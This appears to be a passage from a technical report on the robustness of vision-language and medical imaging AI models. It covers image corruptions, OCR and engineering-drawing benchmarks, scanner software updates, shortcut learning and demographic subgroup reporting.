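| Strong elastic warping | 25.3 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Mirror flip | 6.9 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
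| Strong darkening | 1.6 |

Glass blur imitates the view through textured glass by scrambling nearby pixels and smoothing the result. As noted earlier, mild glass blur did more damage than strong darkening, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The same paper reports that the three Qwen3-VL models lost 4.0 points to darkening, which is hard to reconcile with the average loss of 1.6 points for all nine models. Those three models lost 7.0 points to mild glass blur, so blur still did more damage than darkening. The Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families lost less than one point to heavy JPEG compression.

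Milder glass blur also did more damage than stronger blur. The Qwen3-VL models lost 7.0 points at the low setting, 5.6 at the middle and 4.1 at the high. The published settings change only the width of the smoothing. If the scrambling stayed the same, wider smoothing would have evened out the jagged edges, so the "mild" setting may have left more of them. About 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench did not follow the expected pattern of greater loss at greater severity.

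Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models tolerate brightness changes because the shapes inside each patch stay intact, whereas warping and resampling rearrange them. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it fits the elastic warping result better than the enlargement result. Enlarging an image shouldn't remove anything from it, so those 30.7 points probably come from mismatch or from how the models' software handles very large images.

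Results on flipped and colour-inverted images need more caution because the answer key stayed the same when the image changed. Mirroring a picture moves an object from the left to the right, and inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about colour. Some of the recorded errors may therefore be accurate descriptions of the altered image.

Average losses also understate how many answers change, because some wrong answers become right. On MMMU-Pro, the set of university-level questions, high-severity corruptions turned 4.5% of answers from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, so the net loss was only 1.7 points even though 7.3% of answers had switched. Someone who scans the same page twice could get different answers even if the model's average score barely changes.

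### OCR-Robust

The questions in VLM-RobustBench are mostly about scenes and general knowledge. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces OCR-Robust, which has 812 questions that require a model to read text in an image and reason about it. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text into characters. One part of OCR-Robust has 482 questions on documents, receipts, street signs, handwriting and written mathematics, and the other has 330 on charts, geometry diagrams and tables.

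A pilot study tested six models on 100 questions, applying 18 kinds of damage to the images. It set the severities with LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look, so that each kind of damage changed the images by a similar visible amount. This makes the comparison fairer than one between arbitrary severity levels. On average, glass blur removed 44.5% of the models' accuracy on undamaged images, elastic warping 31.0%, slight rotation 14.2%, random sensor-like noise about 10% and brightness changes 5.8%. The weakness to spatial damage therefore isn't just a result of how VLM-RobustBench set its severities.

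The main test used glass blur, motion blur, elastic warping, colour shift and snow, each at three severities. Cheng and colleagues chose them partly because they separate strong models from weak ones, and they left out pixelation because it made the text unreadable. The scores therefore don't estimate how models do on a typical office scan. Average retention and worst-case retention compare each of the 15 damaged scores with the clean score:

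$$RCR = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c,s}\min\left(\frac{A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}},\,1\right), \qquad WCR = \frac{\min_{c,s} A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The cap at 1 prevents a chance gain in one condition from offsetting a loss in another. A combined index is the cube root of the product of clean accuracy (as a fraction), RCR and WCR, so a collapse in one condition lowers the index even when clean accuracy is high.

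Across the 18 systems, worst-case retention averaged 0.826 on document-like images and 0.676 on structured images (charts, geometry and tables). The lowest of 15 scores will usually fall a little below the clean score by chance, especially on the smaller set, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Structured images depend more on exact positions and colours. The colour-shift test, for example, moves the red, green and blue layers of an image apart by 3 to 5 pixels, which splits a thin black line into three coloured ones. This is a serious problem in a chart whose legend identifies each line by its colour. Several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on structured images at the strongest setting.

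The most accurate model on clean images fell behind Gemini-3-Flash under distortion. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 78.2% on clean charts, geometry and tables but only 48.8% in its worst condition, while Gemini-3-Flash scored 71.5% and 61.5%. Asking three other models to reason step by step raised their clean scores but did little for worst-case retention, since more reasoning can't help much if the model has misread a number. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594.

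Real photographs often combine several kinds of damage. In a small test with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy on the document-like set from 61.6% to 49.0%, a drop nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. Other pairs lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects, so single-corruption tests can underestimate or overestimate the effect of combined damage.

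### From a misread character to a wrong calculation

Cheng and colleagues argue that text differs from ordinary scenes because a small visual change can produce a different symbol, and each later step treats that symbol as correct. For example, a steel plate measuring 300 × 200 × 8 mm weighs 3.8 kg. A model that misreads the 8 as a 3 will calculate 1.4 kg, even if its arithmetic is correct.

The consequences of a misread character depend on which character it is and how the calculation uses it. Reading 18.25 as 18.26 rarely matters. Reading a rod's diameter as 8 mm instead of 6 mm overstates its cross-section, and so its strength in tension, by 78%, because the area grows with the square of the diameter. A person may notice a lost decimal point in 12.5, because a part ten times too large couldn't fit, but is less likely to question a plausible diameter like 8 mm.

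OCR-Robust scores only final answers, so it can't show how many errors began with a misread symbol and how many with poor reasoning. It does compare models that read the image directly with pipelines in which a program called PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 transcribed the image and a language model answered from the transcript alone. The worst-condition figures below are clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention.

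| Model | Input | Documents, clean | Documents, worst | Charts, geometry and tables, clean | Charts, geometry and tables, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Image | 61% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | Extracted text | 53% | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (thinking) | Image | 79% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (thinking) | Extracted text | 65% | 52% | 49% | 32% |

Reading the image directly was more accurate than working from a transcript in every comparison, even on clean images. A transcript of a chart can omit the heights of its bars and the colours of its lines, and the language model can't check the image for them. On structured images, the GPT-5.1 pipeline had better worst-case retention than GPT-5.1 alone (0.805 against 0.762), but only because its accuracy was so low to begin with. The test used only one text extractor, and a better one might narrow the gap. A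 transcript does let a person check what the software read before anyone relies on the answer.

### Accuracy on clean technical drawings

Technical drawings combine the difficulties of text and charts, and models make mistakes on them even when the image is clean. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, January 2026) tested ten models on architectural and engineering drawings. The best models answered up to 95% of questions about printed text correctly, but models were much worse at counting symbols. On 120 clear floor plans, Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, gave the exact number of doors on 39% and the exact number of windows on 34%. It did far better with bedrooms (89%) and toilets (82%), which often have printed labels.

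Some of the counting errors may come from the counting rules rather than from the models' vision. Under the prompt's rules, a double door counts as two doors, but a row of adjoining windows counts as one window. Requiring an exact count is also strict. Gemini's door counts were off by an average of 15%, though that is still too inaccurate for a builder ordering doors.

In *MechVQA*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in mechanical drawings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 97.7% on text and tables and 87.7% on dimensions and annotations, but 58.0% on matching different views of an object and 46.0% on how the parts of an assembly fit together. A 4-billion-parameter model that the team trained on other drawings from the collection scored 90.7% on dimensions and annotations and 64.0% on matching views.

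These scores probably overstate accuracy on everyday drawings. Experts removed poor scans before the test. Many reference answers came from a vote among several strong models, and the team discarded questions without a clear majority, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

Reading a service manual requires connecting each number on a diagram to the right part. In *Enginuity*, Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 Chat and Claude Opus 4.7, on 494 diagrams from US military manuals, asking them to list every numbered part. The models recovered between 61% and 87% of the numbers. Tesseract, a conventional OCR program, recovered 1.2% when combined with a simple rule for finding numbered items. The score penalizes missing numbers but not invented ones. If a diagram's parts are numbered from 1 to 20, a model could score well by listing those numbers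 without locating any part.

The models' part descriptions scored at most 0.18 out of 1 for word overlap with the manuals, but these scores are weak evidence of how well the models read, because the table with the official descriptions wasn't in the image. Where the lines between numbers and parts crowded together or overlapped, some models named a part correctly but attached it to the wrong number, which is better evidence of misreading. When Kumar and colleagues included the tables and asked 60 expert-written questions, another model gave the answers average scores of 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5.

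### Reading parts of a drawing separately

A system can avoid shrinking a whole sheet by finding the important regions first and reading each one at full size. In *A Multi-Stage Hybrid Framework for Automated Interpretation of Multi-View Engineering Drawings*, Khan, Yong and colleagues (2025) used one detector to find the views, notes and title block (the panel that identifies the drawing), and another to find dimensions and symbols at any angle. Small vision-language models then read the cropped pieces. Unlike a pipeline that extracts text first, this design keeps the image until the final step. Its angled detection boxes also help with sideways text, which ordinary OCR often fails to read.

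The F1 score, which combines missed and false readings, was 0.923 for dimensions and 0.965 for tolerance symbols. It was only 0.533 for title blocks, which Khan and colleagues gave to a model without special training. The system found 99.1% of the correct dimension readings, but 13.6% of the readings it produced were wrong, so its output would still need a lot of checking. The team evaluated the stages separately, so errors by the detectors would add to these errors.

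### Historical scans

Many organisations need to read drawings that predate digital design, and the files are often of poor quality. *BLUEPRINT* (Seefried, Eldegaway and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of about 166,000 engineering drawings, including low-resolution scans, crooked scans and pages where ink shows through from the other side. The paper's search system placed a relevant file in its top three results for about 72% of test queries. Search can tolerate some misreading, because a file with one garbled word may still match on others, but a machinist who needs a hole's diameter needs that number to be read correctly.

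*Open-Source VLMs for Engineering Drawing Metadata* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured reading accuracy on bridge drawings, including old scans. Without special training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed to locate the title block on any of 64 test drawings. After training on 450 drawings, it succeeded on 60. Most failures involved unusual title block placement, severe image damage, or unclear boundaries with nearby tables.

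A separately trained version then read three fields from title blocks that people had already cropped. It got 76% of characters right on printed blocks and 86% on mostly handwritten ones. The handwritten blocks had simpler layouts, while the printed ones packed text into dense tables, so crowding may have mattered more than lettering quality. On printed blocks, accuracy reached 99% for the drawing's scale, which is short and has a regular format. Peng and colleagues didn't compare clean and damaged versions of the same drawing, so we can't tell from their results how much scanning reduced accuracy.

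### Drawings photographed in poor light

None of these drawing studies photographed the same sheets in good and poor light. The nearest evidence comes from pages of text. In *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, Urbanski and Peters took 720 questions from US university entrance exams and made 22 versions of each page: one clean, and seven levels each of blur, perspective distortion, and darkening with added noise. In 2025 they tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 Vision and a LLaVA-OneVision model, all since superseded. All three models transcribed the dark, noisy pages better than the blurred or tilted ones. Only heavier blur significantly lowered Gemini's accuracy in answering the questions.

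The result suggests that moderate darkness alone shouldn't stop a model from reading a drawing's larger text, but the result applies less well to fine detail. The exam pages had 300 dots per inch, and they contained ordinary paragraphs, so a model could often guess a damaged word from the rest of the sentence. A model has much less context for guessing a damaged dimension, because 37.5 and 31.5 are both reasonable lengths. Photon noise also hides a drawing's thin lines and decimal points first.

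The test also darkened finished images, whereas a real camera in a dim workshop usually lengthens the exposure. Hand movement then adds motion blur, and shooting at an angle adds perspective distortion. The models handled these two kinds of damage worst, and a real photograph may combine both with low light. The exam results therefore probably overstate how well the models would read photographed drawings. A fair test would photograph the same sheets at several measured light levels, first with a fixed camera and then with a handheld one, and score dimensions, symbols and the links between them separately.

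### How errors add up across a sheet

Small error rates matter because a drawing may be useless, or dangerous, with one wrong dimension. Suppose a sheet has 80 dimensions of four characters each, such as "12.5", which makes 320 characters. If a model reads each character correctly with probability $p$, and errors occur independently, the chance of getting the whole sheet right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^{320}$$

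A model that reads 99.9% of characters correctly has a 73% chance of reading a sheet without error. At 99% accuracy, the chance falls to 4%, and the average number of wrong dimensions per sheet rises from about 0.3 to about 3. For a 95% chance of an error-free sheet, the model would need to read 99.984% of characters correctly, which is about one error in 6,200 characters.

Treating character errors as independent is a strong assumption. If they were independent, a 10% character error rate would cause errors in about 41% of five-letter words. Urbanski and Peters found that the character error rate was only slightly lower than the word error rate, so the models were mostly getting whole words wrong rather than single letters. The table shows what would happen if errors on a drawing also affected whole dimensions rather than single characters.

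| Characters read correctly | All 80 dimensions right, independent errors | All 80 right, errors affect whole dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 73% | 92% |
| 99% | 4% | 45% |

Errors can cluster even more heavily on a few sheets. If 95 of 100 sheets are perfect and the other five have only 80% of their characters right, overall accuracy is still 99%. Average character accuracy therefore doesn't show how many sheets someone can use without correction. Developers need to count error-free sheets directly, with separate counts for good and poor scans.

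On some drawings, software can catch misread dimensions by checking them against each other. If adjoining lengths of 40, 25 and 35 mm appear beside an overall length of 100 mm, and the model misreads the 25 as 26, the software can flag that the lengths add up to 101. A hole diameter that appears only once can't be checked this way, so a person has to compare it with the original drawing.

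## How scanners, artefacts and patient mix degrade medical image models

Medical scanners build images from measurements such as radio signals, X-ray counts and reflected light. A fault in those measurements can look like disease, and a software update can alter every image a hospital produces. A model's accuracy also depends on the patients, who may differ from those in its training data.

### How artefacts hide or imitate disease

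An artefact is a feature of a medical image that comes from the imaging process or the patient's movement, not from anatomy. Motion, noise and uneven brightness affect most kinds of scan, but they arise differently in each.

An MRI scanner records radio signals from hydrogen in the body, and each reading carries information about the whole slice. Software combines many readings, often taken over several minutes, into one picture. If the patient moves partway through, the readings no longer fit together, so the picture blurs and shows faint, displaced copies of bright structures, called ghosts. The ghost of a pulsing blood vessel can appear over healthy brain tissue and look like a small lesion, while blur can hide a real one. Noise, which comes mostly from random electrical signals in the patient's body and the receiving coil, can also hide a faint lesion.

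An MRI scanner's receiver coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly than distant tissue, which gives the image a smooth change in brightness called a bias field. Suppose healthy white matter has a value of 100 and a lesion 120. Where the coil receives 20% less signal, the lesion drops to 96, which is darker than healthy white matter elsewhere in the scan. A radiologist still sees a bright spot because the surrounding tissue has dimmed to 80. A model that relies on absolute brightness can miss the lesion, or mistake healthy tissue close to the coil for disease.

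X-ray images have the same photon noise as photographs taken in low light. Some photons also scatter off tissue and reach the detector in the wrong place, which adds a haze. Contrast halves if as many scattered photons as direct ones arrive. The haze can hide a small nodule or resemble the cloudy patches of pneumonia. Breathing during the exposure blurs fine detail in the lungs, and standing at a slight angle can make one lung look whiter than the other.

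Optical coherence tomography (OCT) shines light into the retina and measures the depth of each reflection, one narrow column at a time. If the eye moves between columns, the retinal layers appear to jump. Light waves reflected from tiny structures interfere and produce a grain called speckle, which can hide a small pocket of fluid. Blood vessels block some of the light, and the shadow below them can look like a gap in a damaged layer.

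A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil. A small pupil or an off-centre camera leaves part of the retina dark, which can hide a bleed. Eye movement blurs away microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of diabetic eye disease. Sensor noise can hide them too, and dust on the lens can leave a dark spot that looks like a bleed.

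### Testing five artefacts on three kinds of scan

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, measured how much artefacts affect VLMs. They took 200 images each of brain MRI, retinal OCT and chest X-ray from public collections, half normal and half diseased. The models had to detect brain tumours, three diseases of the central retina, and pneumonia or COVID-19.

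The researchers used the TorchIO software library to add noise, motion, bias fields, cropping and rotation. Weak artefacts left the images readable, but strong ones were meant to make diagnosis impossible, so the right response was to point out the poor image quality. They tested GPT-4o, two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 11B, and two medical models, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. Stronger models have since replaced most of these.

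| | Brain MRI | Retinal OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, original images | 64.5% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.34% | −9.06% | −10.46% |
| Implied accuracy with weak artefacts | about 62% | about 55% | about 54% |
| Strong artefacts flagged | 19.4% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

These small declines matter more because the models scored only slightly above the 50% they would have got by answering "diseased" every time. Weak artefacts removed about 15% of that lead on MRI and more than half of it on OCT and X-ray. These proportions are only a rough guide, because the study counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that often refused could score below 50%.

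With weak artefacts, the models missed more disease on MRI and OCT but detected more of it on X-rays. Cheng and colleagues suggest the X-ray result arises because artefacts that whiten the lungs look like pneumonia. In the most severe case they highlight, BiomedCLIP's accuracy on noisy X-rays fell from 76.0% to 46.6%, no better than chance. When asked to reason step by step, MedGemma sometimes gave reasoning that pointed to one answer and then chose the other. This happened on 20.4% of the original X-rays and 42.7% of those with weak motion artefacts.

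Some artefacts raised accuracy. Cropping brain scans raised the later Claude version's accuracy by 13.3%, to 73.9%, probably because it removed empty background and left the tumour larger in the frame. A bias field improved GPT-4o's tumour detection by 8.9%. The researchers think GPT-4o may have refused fewer questions about the altered images, which would raise its score even if it was no better at recognising tumours. BiomedCLIP's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.1% on noisy MRI scans, but with 200 images the margin of error is about 5 points either way.

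Success at flagging strong artefacts varied widely by model and type of artefact. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise and 82.5% of those with strong motion, but none of the strongly rotated ones. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of the scans with strong motion, and GPT-4o flagged 23.0%. Rotation is a questionable test because a rotated scan can still show the anatomy and a person can turn it back. Including it probably makes the averages in the table look worse than they should.

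The later Claude version flagged 5.1% of very noisy MRI scans when the prompt allowed only an answer such as "diseased" or "normal", and 62.9% when it allowed an open answer. (The paper gives the same figure for motion, so one of the two may be an error.) A hospital system that accepts only yes or no could therefore suppress most of a model's warnings. But open answers didn't always help. On X-rays with weak motion, GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 80.9% with the restricted prompt to 33.1% when the model was asked to reason step by step, which the researchers attribute to more frequent refusals.

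Cheng and colleagues also tested real poor-quality fundus photographs from a collection covering 147 Chinese hospitals. MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower on poor but readable photographs than on good ones, and its specificity was 77.5% lower, so it wrongly reported disease in many healthy eyes. It did flag 78% of the unreadable photographs. The good and poor photographs showed different eyes, so image quality may not explain the whole drop.

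### Results for newer models

Newer models have also lost accuracy on degraded scans, though often only a few points on multiple-choice questions. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 24,894 question-answer pairs covering seven kinds of imaging. They applied 18 kinds of degradation at two levels. Radiologists set the first level to keep diagnostic features intact and the second to make diagnosis difficult but still possible.

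Accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points across the two levels of image damage. GPT-5 fell 3.5 points to 64.5%, and GPT-5.1 fell 5.9 points to 49.6%. The nine commercial models lost the most accuracy to scanner artefacts (5.4 points) and motion (4.3), and the least to brightness and contrast changes (2.2). For many models, accuracy fell much more between the first and second levels than between clean images and the first level, so the average understates the effect of heavy damage.

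Radiologists also removed questions that the damage had made unanswerable, so the remaining losses probably come from mismatch with the training images, not missing information. Better training could reduce them.

Liu and colleagues asked the models each question ten times and treated consistent answers as a sign of confidence. The answers stayed consistent as accuracy fell, and the gap between consistency and accuracy widened as the images became more damaged. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to check whether a damaged image has caused a wrong answer.

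*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss for one of the same models. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 36.1 points on the paper's image questions, compared with 2.9 in MedQ-Deg, although both tests drew on the same question collection. Part of the difference may come from severity, which Cui and colleagues set with a numerical measure of image similarity instead of radiologists' judgement. But they also report that even the most damaging alterations caused drops of only about 8 points, which is hard to reconcile with a 36-point loss for one of five models. The other four models lost less than 8 points, so the Gemini figure needs confirmation.

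Cui and colleagues' results on locating structures are more worrying. They trained two versions of MedGemma to draw a box around a named structure. When the images were altered, the share of correct boxes fell from 65.4% to 22.3% for one version and from 69.2% to 29.0% for the other. A model can often choose the right answer from a list without locating a lesion exactly, but a surgeon or radiotherapy planner needs the location. They also tested models that outline structures. Nine of the 15 most damaging alterations were specific to medical imaging, such as light reflections in endoscopy, and are missing from general corruption benchmarks.

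Resolution can affect diagnosis too. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), low-resolution images lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by about 11%, from 3.28 to 2.90. Claude 4.1 Opus scored about the same at both resolutions.

The most recent models still often report lesions that aren't visible in the scan. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of Gemini 4. Software erased lesions from scans and filled the space with plausible tissue, and the models then answered questions such as "Is there a polyp?" They reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions as present. When the lesion was intact, they answered correctly 83% to 89% of the time.

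The overall figure is hard to interpret because two trainee physicians also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of the erased images. Some erasures may have left signs of disease. In colonoscopy, the physicians' readings suggested that the erasures had worked, but the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. A 4-billion-parameter model that Gurram trained on pairs of original and edited images reported only 1% of them.

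If an artefact completely hides a polyp but the test keeps the original answer key, a "yes" about the polyp would still count as correct. A model that guesses can therefore appear robust, as with LLaVA-Med-7B's constant "yes" answers.

### When a software update changes the measurements

Artificial artefacts are only a substitute for real changes in equipment. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software*, studied a real change in shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that measures tissue stiffness. The machine pushes on tissue with a pulse of sound and times the resulting ripple. The ripple travels faster in stiff tissue, and breast cancers are often stiff.

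The team trained models on 1,288 women with breast masses, measured at several international centres with the original software. They tested the models on 385 patients at a single centre, where a physician had measured each mass with both the original and the updated software. Since the masses were the same, any difference came from the measurements. The average wave speed in the first measurement rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second with the updated software. The models used these speeds and patient details such as age as inputs, not pixels.

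| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (joined straight-line segments) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Two of the three models ranked patients better after the update, even though the measurements no longer matched their training data. The new software covers a wider range of speeds and shows very stiff and very small masses better, so it probably separated cancers from benign masses more clearly. A model that uses a weighted sum keeps patients in the same order when high speeds become even higher. A MARS model's fit can bend and may give odd results beyond the speeds it learned from, which may explain the third model's decline, though the evidence for that decline is weak (p = 0.045). The researchers left a fourth model out of the main comparison because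 it was poorly calibrated even with the original software.

A model can have a good AUC but a badly placed threshold, as in the earlier pneumonia example. The same thing happened when researchers in Aberdeen ran version 2.0.1 of Mia, a commercial mammography program, on 55,916 breast screenings from 2016 to 2019 in the Grampian region of Scotland. In their results, published in 2023, Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the manufacturer's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests. The screening service recalled 5.0%. The manufacturer had calibrated Mia on an older model of the brand of mammography machine used in Grampian.

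The company then used some of the local data to set a higher threshold, which revealed a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped when a software update changed the mammography machines' images.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, with the first local threshold | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

Nobody had changed Mia. Four machines received the update at different times, and the jump followed the update on each one, so a sudden change in the women being screened is an unlikely explanation. The human readers' accuracy did not fall.

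Using separate thresholds for the old and new software lowered Mia's overall recall rate to 13.0%. Mia would then have flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 86.1% for the first reader, who recalled 5.4% of the women. It also flagged 47 of the 138 cancers found between screening rounds. But setting the thresholds required more than 10,000 screenings for calibration, which a small clinic could not easily collect.

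A large test doesn't rule out a distribution shift in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five services in the UK's National Health Service. When the system later ran on live cases at 12 sites, without influencing care, the researchers found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

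Some products transfer better. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes an August 2026 study of RBfracture, a commercial program, on 500 patients at each of three hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Overall sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86% and specificity from 93% to 96%, but sensitivity for wrists and hands was 75% at one hospital and 91–94% at the other two.

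### Shortcut learning

A model can also fail at a new hospital because it learned to recognise the hospital its training images came from. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 chest X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from another where 2% do. A model that ignores the lungs and scores every image from the first hospital above every image from the second has an AUC of 0.76 on the pooled images, but only 0.50 within each hospital. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital exposes a shortcut that the pooled figure hides.

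In an early demonstration in 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that neural networks could identify the hospital system behind a chest X-ray almost perfectly, and that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on images from outside hospitals. Models can rely on visible or subtle clues other than the disease itself. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains, left and right markers on X-rays, surgical pen marks on skin and the make of MRI scanner. A chest drain is particularly unhelpful because doctors insert it after they have found the problem. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds image resolution and hospital routines.

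Public datasets can contain such clues by accident. In the X-ray collection that Cheng and colleagues used, the normal and ordinary pneumonia images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 images came from other public sources. If most of the COVID-19 patients were adults, a classifier trained on the collection could tell their images from the others by body size.

Recent work on brain MRI suggests that even models pretrained on very large collections do not learn to ignore the scanner. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) examined two pretrained models' representations of scans from nine sites, collected for research on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Simple classifiers identified the site from these representations more accurately than they identified the diagnosis. The only site with a Philips 3-tesla scanner stood apart from the rest. *Dataset-Specific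 Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) connects such differences to the failure of brain MRI models on new datasets.

Being able to identify the site from a network's representation does not prove that the network uses site as a shortcut. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shows that this can be possible even before pretraining. The scans already differ between sites, and an untrained network preserves those differences. Sites can also differ in the people they recruit, so some of the signal may reflect real differences between patients.

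*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a representation contains from information that a model relies on. Stronger evidence that a model relies on scanner information comes from changing the scanner while keeping the tissue the same, and checking whether the model's answer changes. The review also warns against removing everything that identifies a hospital, because a specialist centre may treat sicker patients, and erasing the information that identifies it can also erase some evidence of severity. Pretrained models therefore still contain information that could be used as a shortcut, and only tests of the finished model can show whether it uses that information.

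VLMs can pick up similar clues from text. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 open models to rate the quality of medical images from 1 to 5. Telling the models that the same images came from a prestigious institution raised the scores by 17.15% on average, and telling them that the images came from an old device lowered the scores by 14.7%. The models could assess each image directly, so they didn't need to infer its quality from the device's age, even though old devices may well produce worse images on average.

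### Patients unlike those in the training data

A model's accuracy depends on the mix of patients in the test, so it can change between hospitals even if the scanners match and the model performs as well on each kind of patient as before. Suppose a model detects 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. At a hospital where 70% of tumours are large, its overall sensitivity is 84.5%. At a screening clinic where only 30% are large, it is 70.5%.

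Other patients may have anatomy or diseases that were rare in the model's training data. What looks normal on a scan changes throughout childhood, and children move more and need lower radiation doses, so their images tend to contain more artefacts. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* cites a 2026 review that found that developers' adult models performed worse on children. Paediatric datasets are small and scattered, and the market is limited, so companies have less reason to build models for children.

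A gap in training left Gurram's small model unable to detect pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung. On a new set of chest X-rays, it detected none of 48 cases. The first stage of training had included only four images with the condition, and later training made the model less likely to report findings. After retraining with more pneumothorax patients, it detected 53 of 100 cases in new patients. Its results on the main test were good before retraining and did not change.

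### How often validation studies report subgroups

Hospitals often can't find published results on how a product performs for patients like theirs. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products for data by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. Of the studies, 392 gave patient numbers by group for at least one of these characteristics, 83 gave performance by group, and 77 (14%) gave both.

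| Characteristic | Studies with group sizes | Also with performance by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |

Reporting of results by group did not clearly improve over the years, and manufacturer funding made no detectable difference. The search ended in November 2024, so the review doesn't cover the newest products.

Missing subgroup results don't prove that a product is biased. Google's mammography study, for example, found no systematic differences between demographic groups. But a good overall score leaves a lot of room for a poor result in one group. If a group makes up a share $x$ of the patients with the disease and overall sensitivity is $S$, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is

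$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

This worst case assumes that every missed patient belongs to the group. Walston and colleagues applied the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% across published results. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the lower limit is zero. These are mathematical limits, not estimates. They are based on each group's share of all patients, which may differ from its share of patients with the disease.

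Reporting the results by group also requires enough patients in each one. For a sensitivity of about 90%, measured to within 5 percentage points either way, a study needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

patients with the disease in each group. Walston and colleagues used a slightly different formula and got 139. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, that means about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. They judged 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets probably too small to compare the sexes.

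*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that only three (15%) of the products it examined, all approved in Japan, reported results by scanner manufacturer. One program detected 65% of lung nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the manufacturer. None of the products reported results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital.

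## Rejecting unusable or unfamiliar images one at a time

A filter in front of a model can stop some bad images before they lead to wrong answers. A quality filter estimates whether an image is good enough to read, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) filter estimates whether it resembles the training data. An image can pass one check and fail the other, including when the model looks for diabetic eye disease in fundus photographs.

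| Image | Good enough to read? | Like the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp fundus photograph from the usual camera | Yes | Yes |
| Sharp chest X-ray, uploaded by mistake | Yes | No |
| Blurred fundus photograph, where the training set had many like it | No | Yes |
| Fundus photograph hidden by a kind of glare absent from training | No | No |

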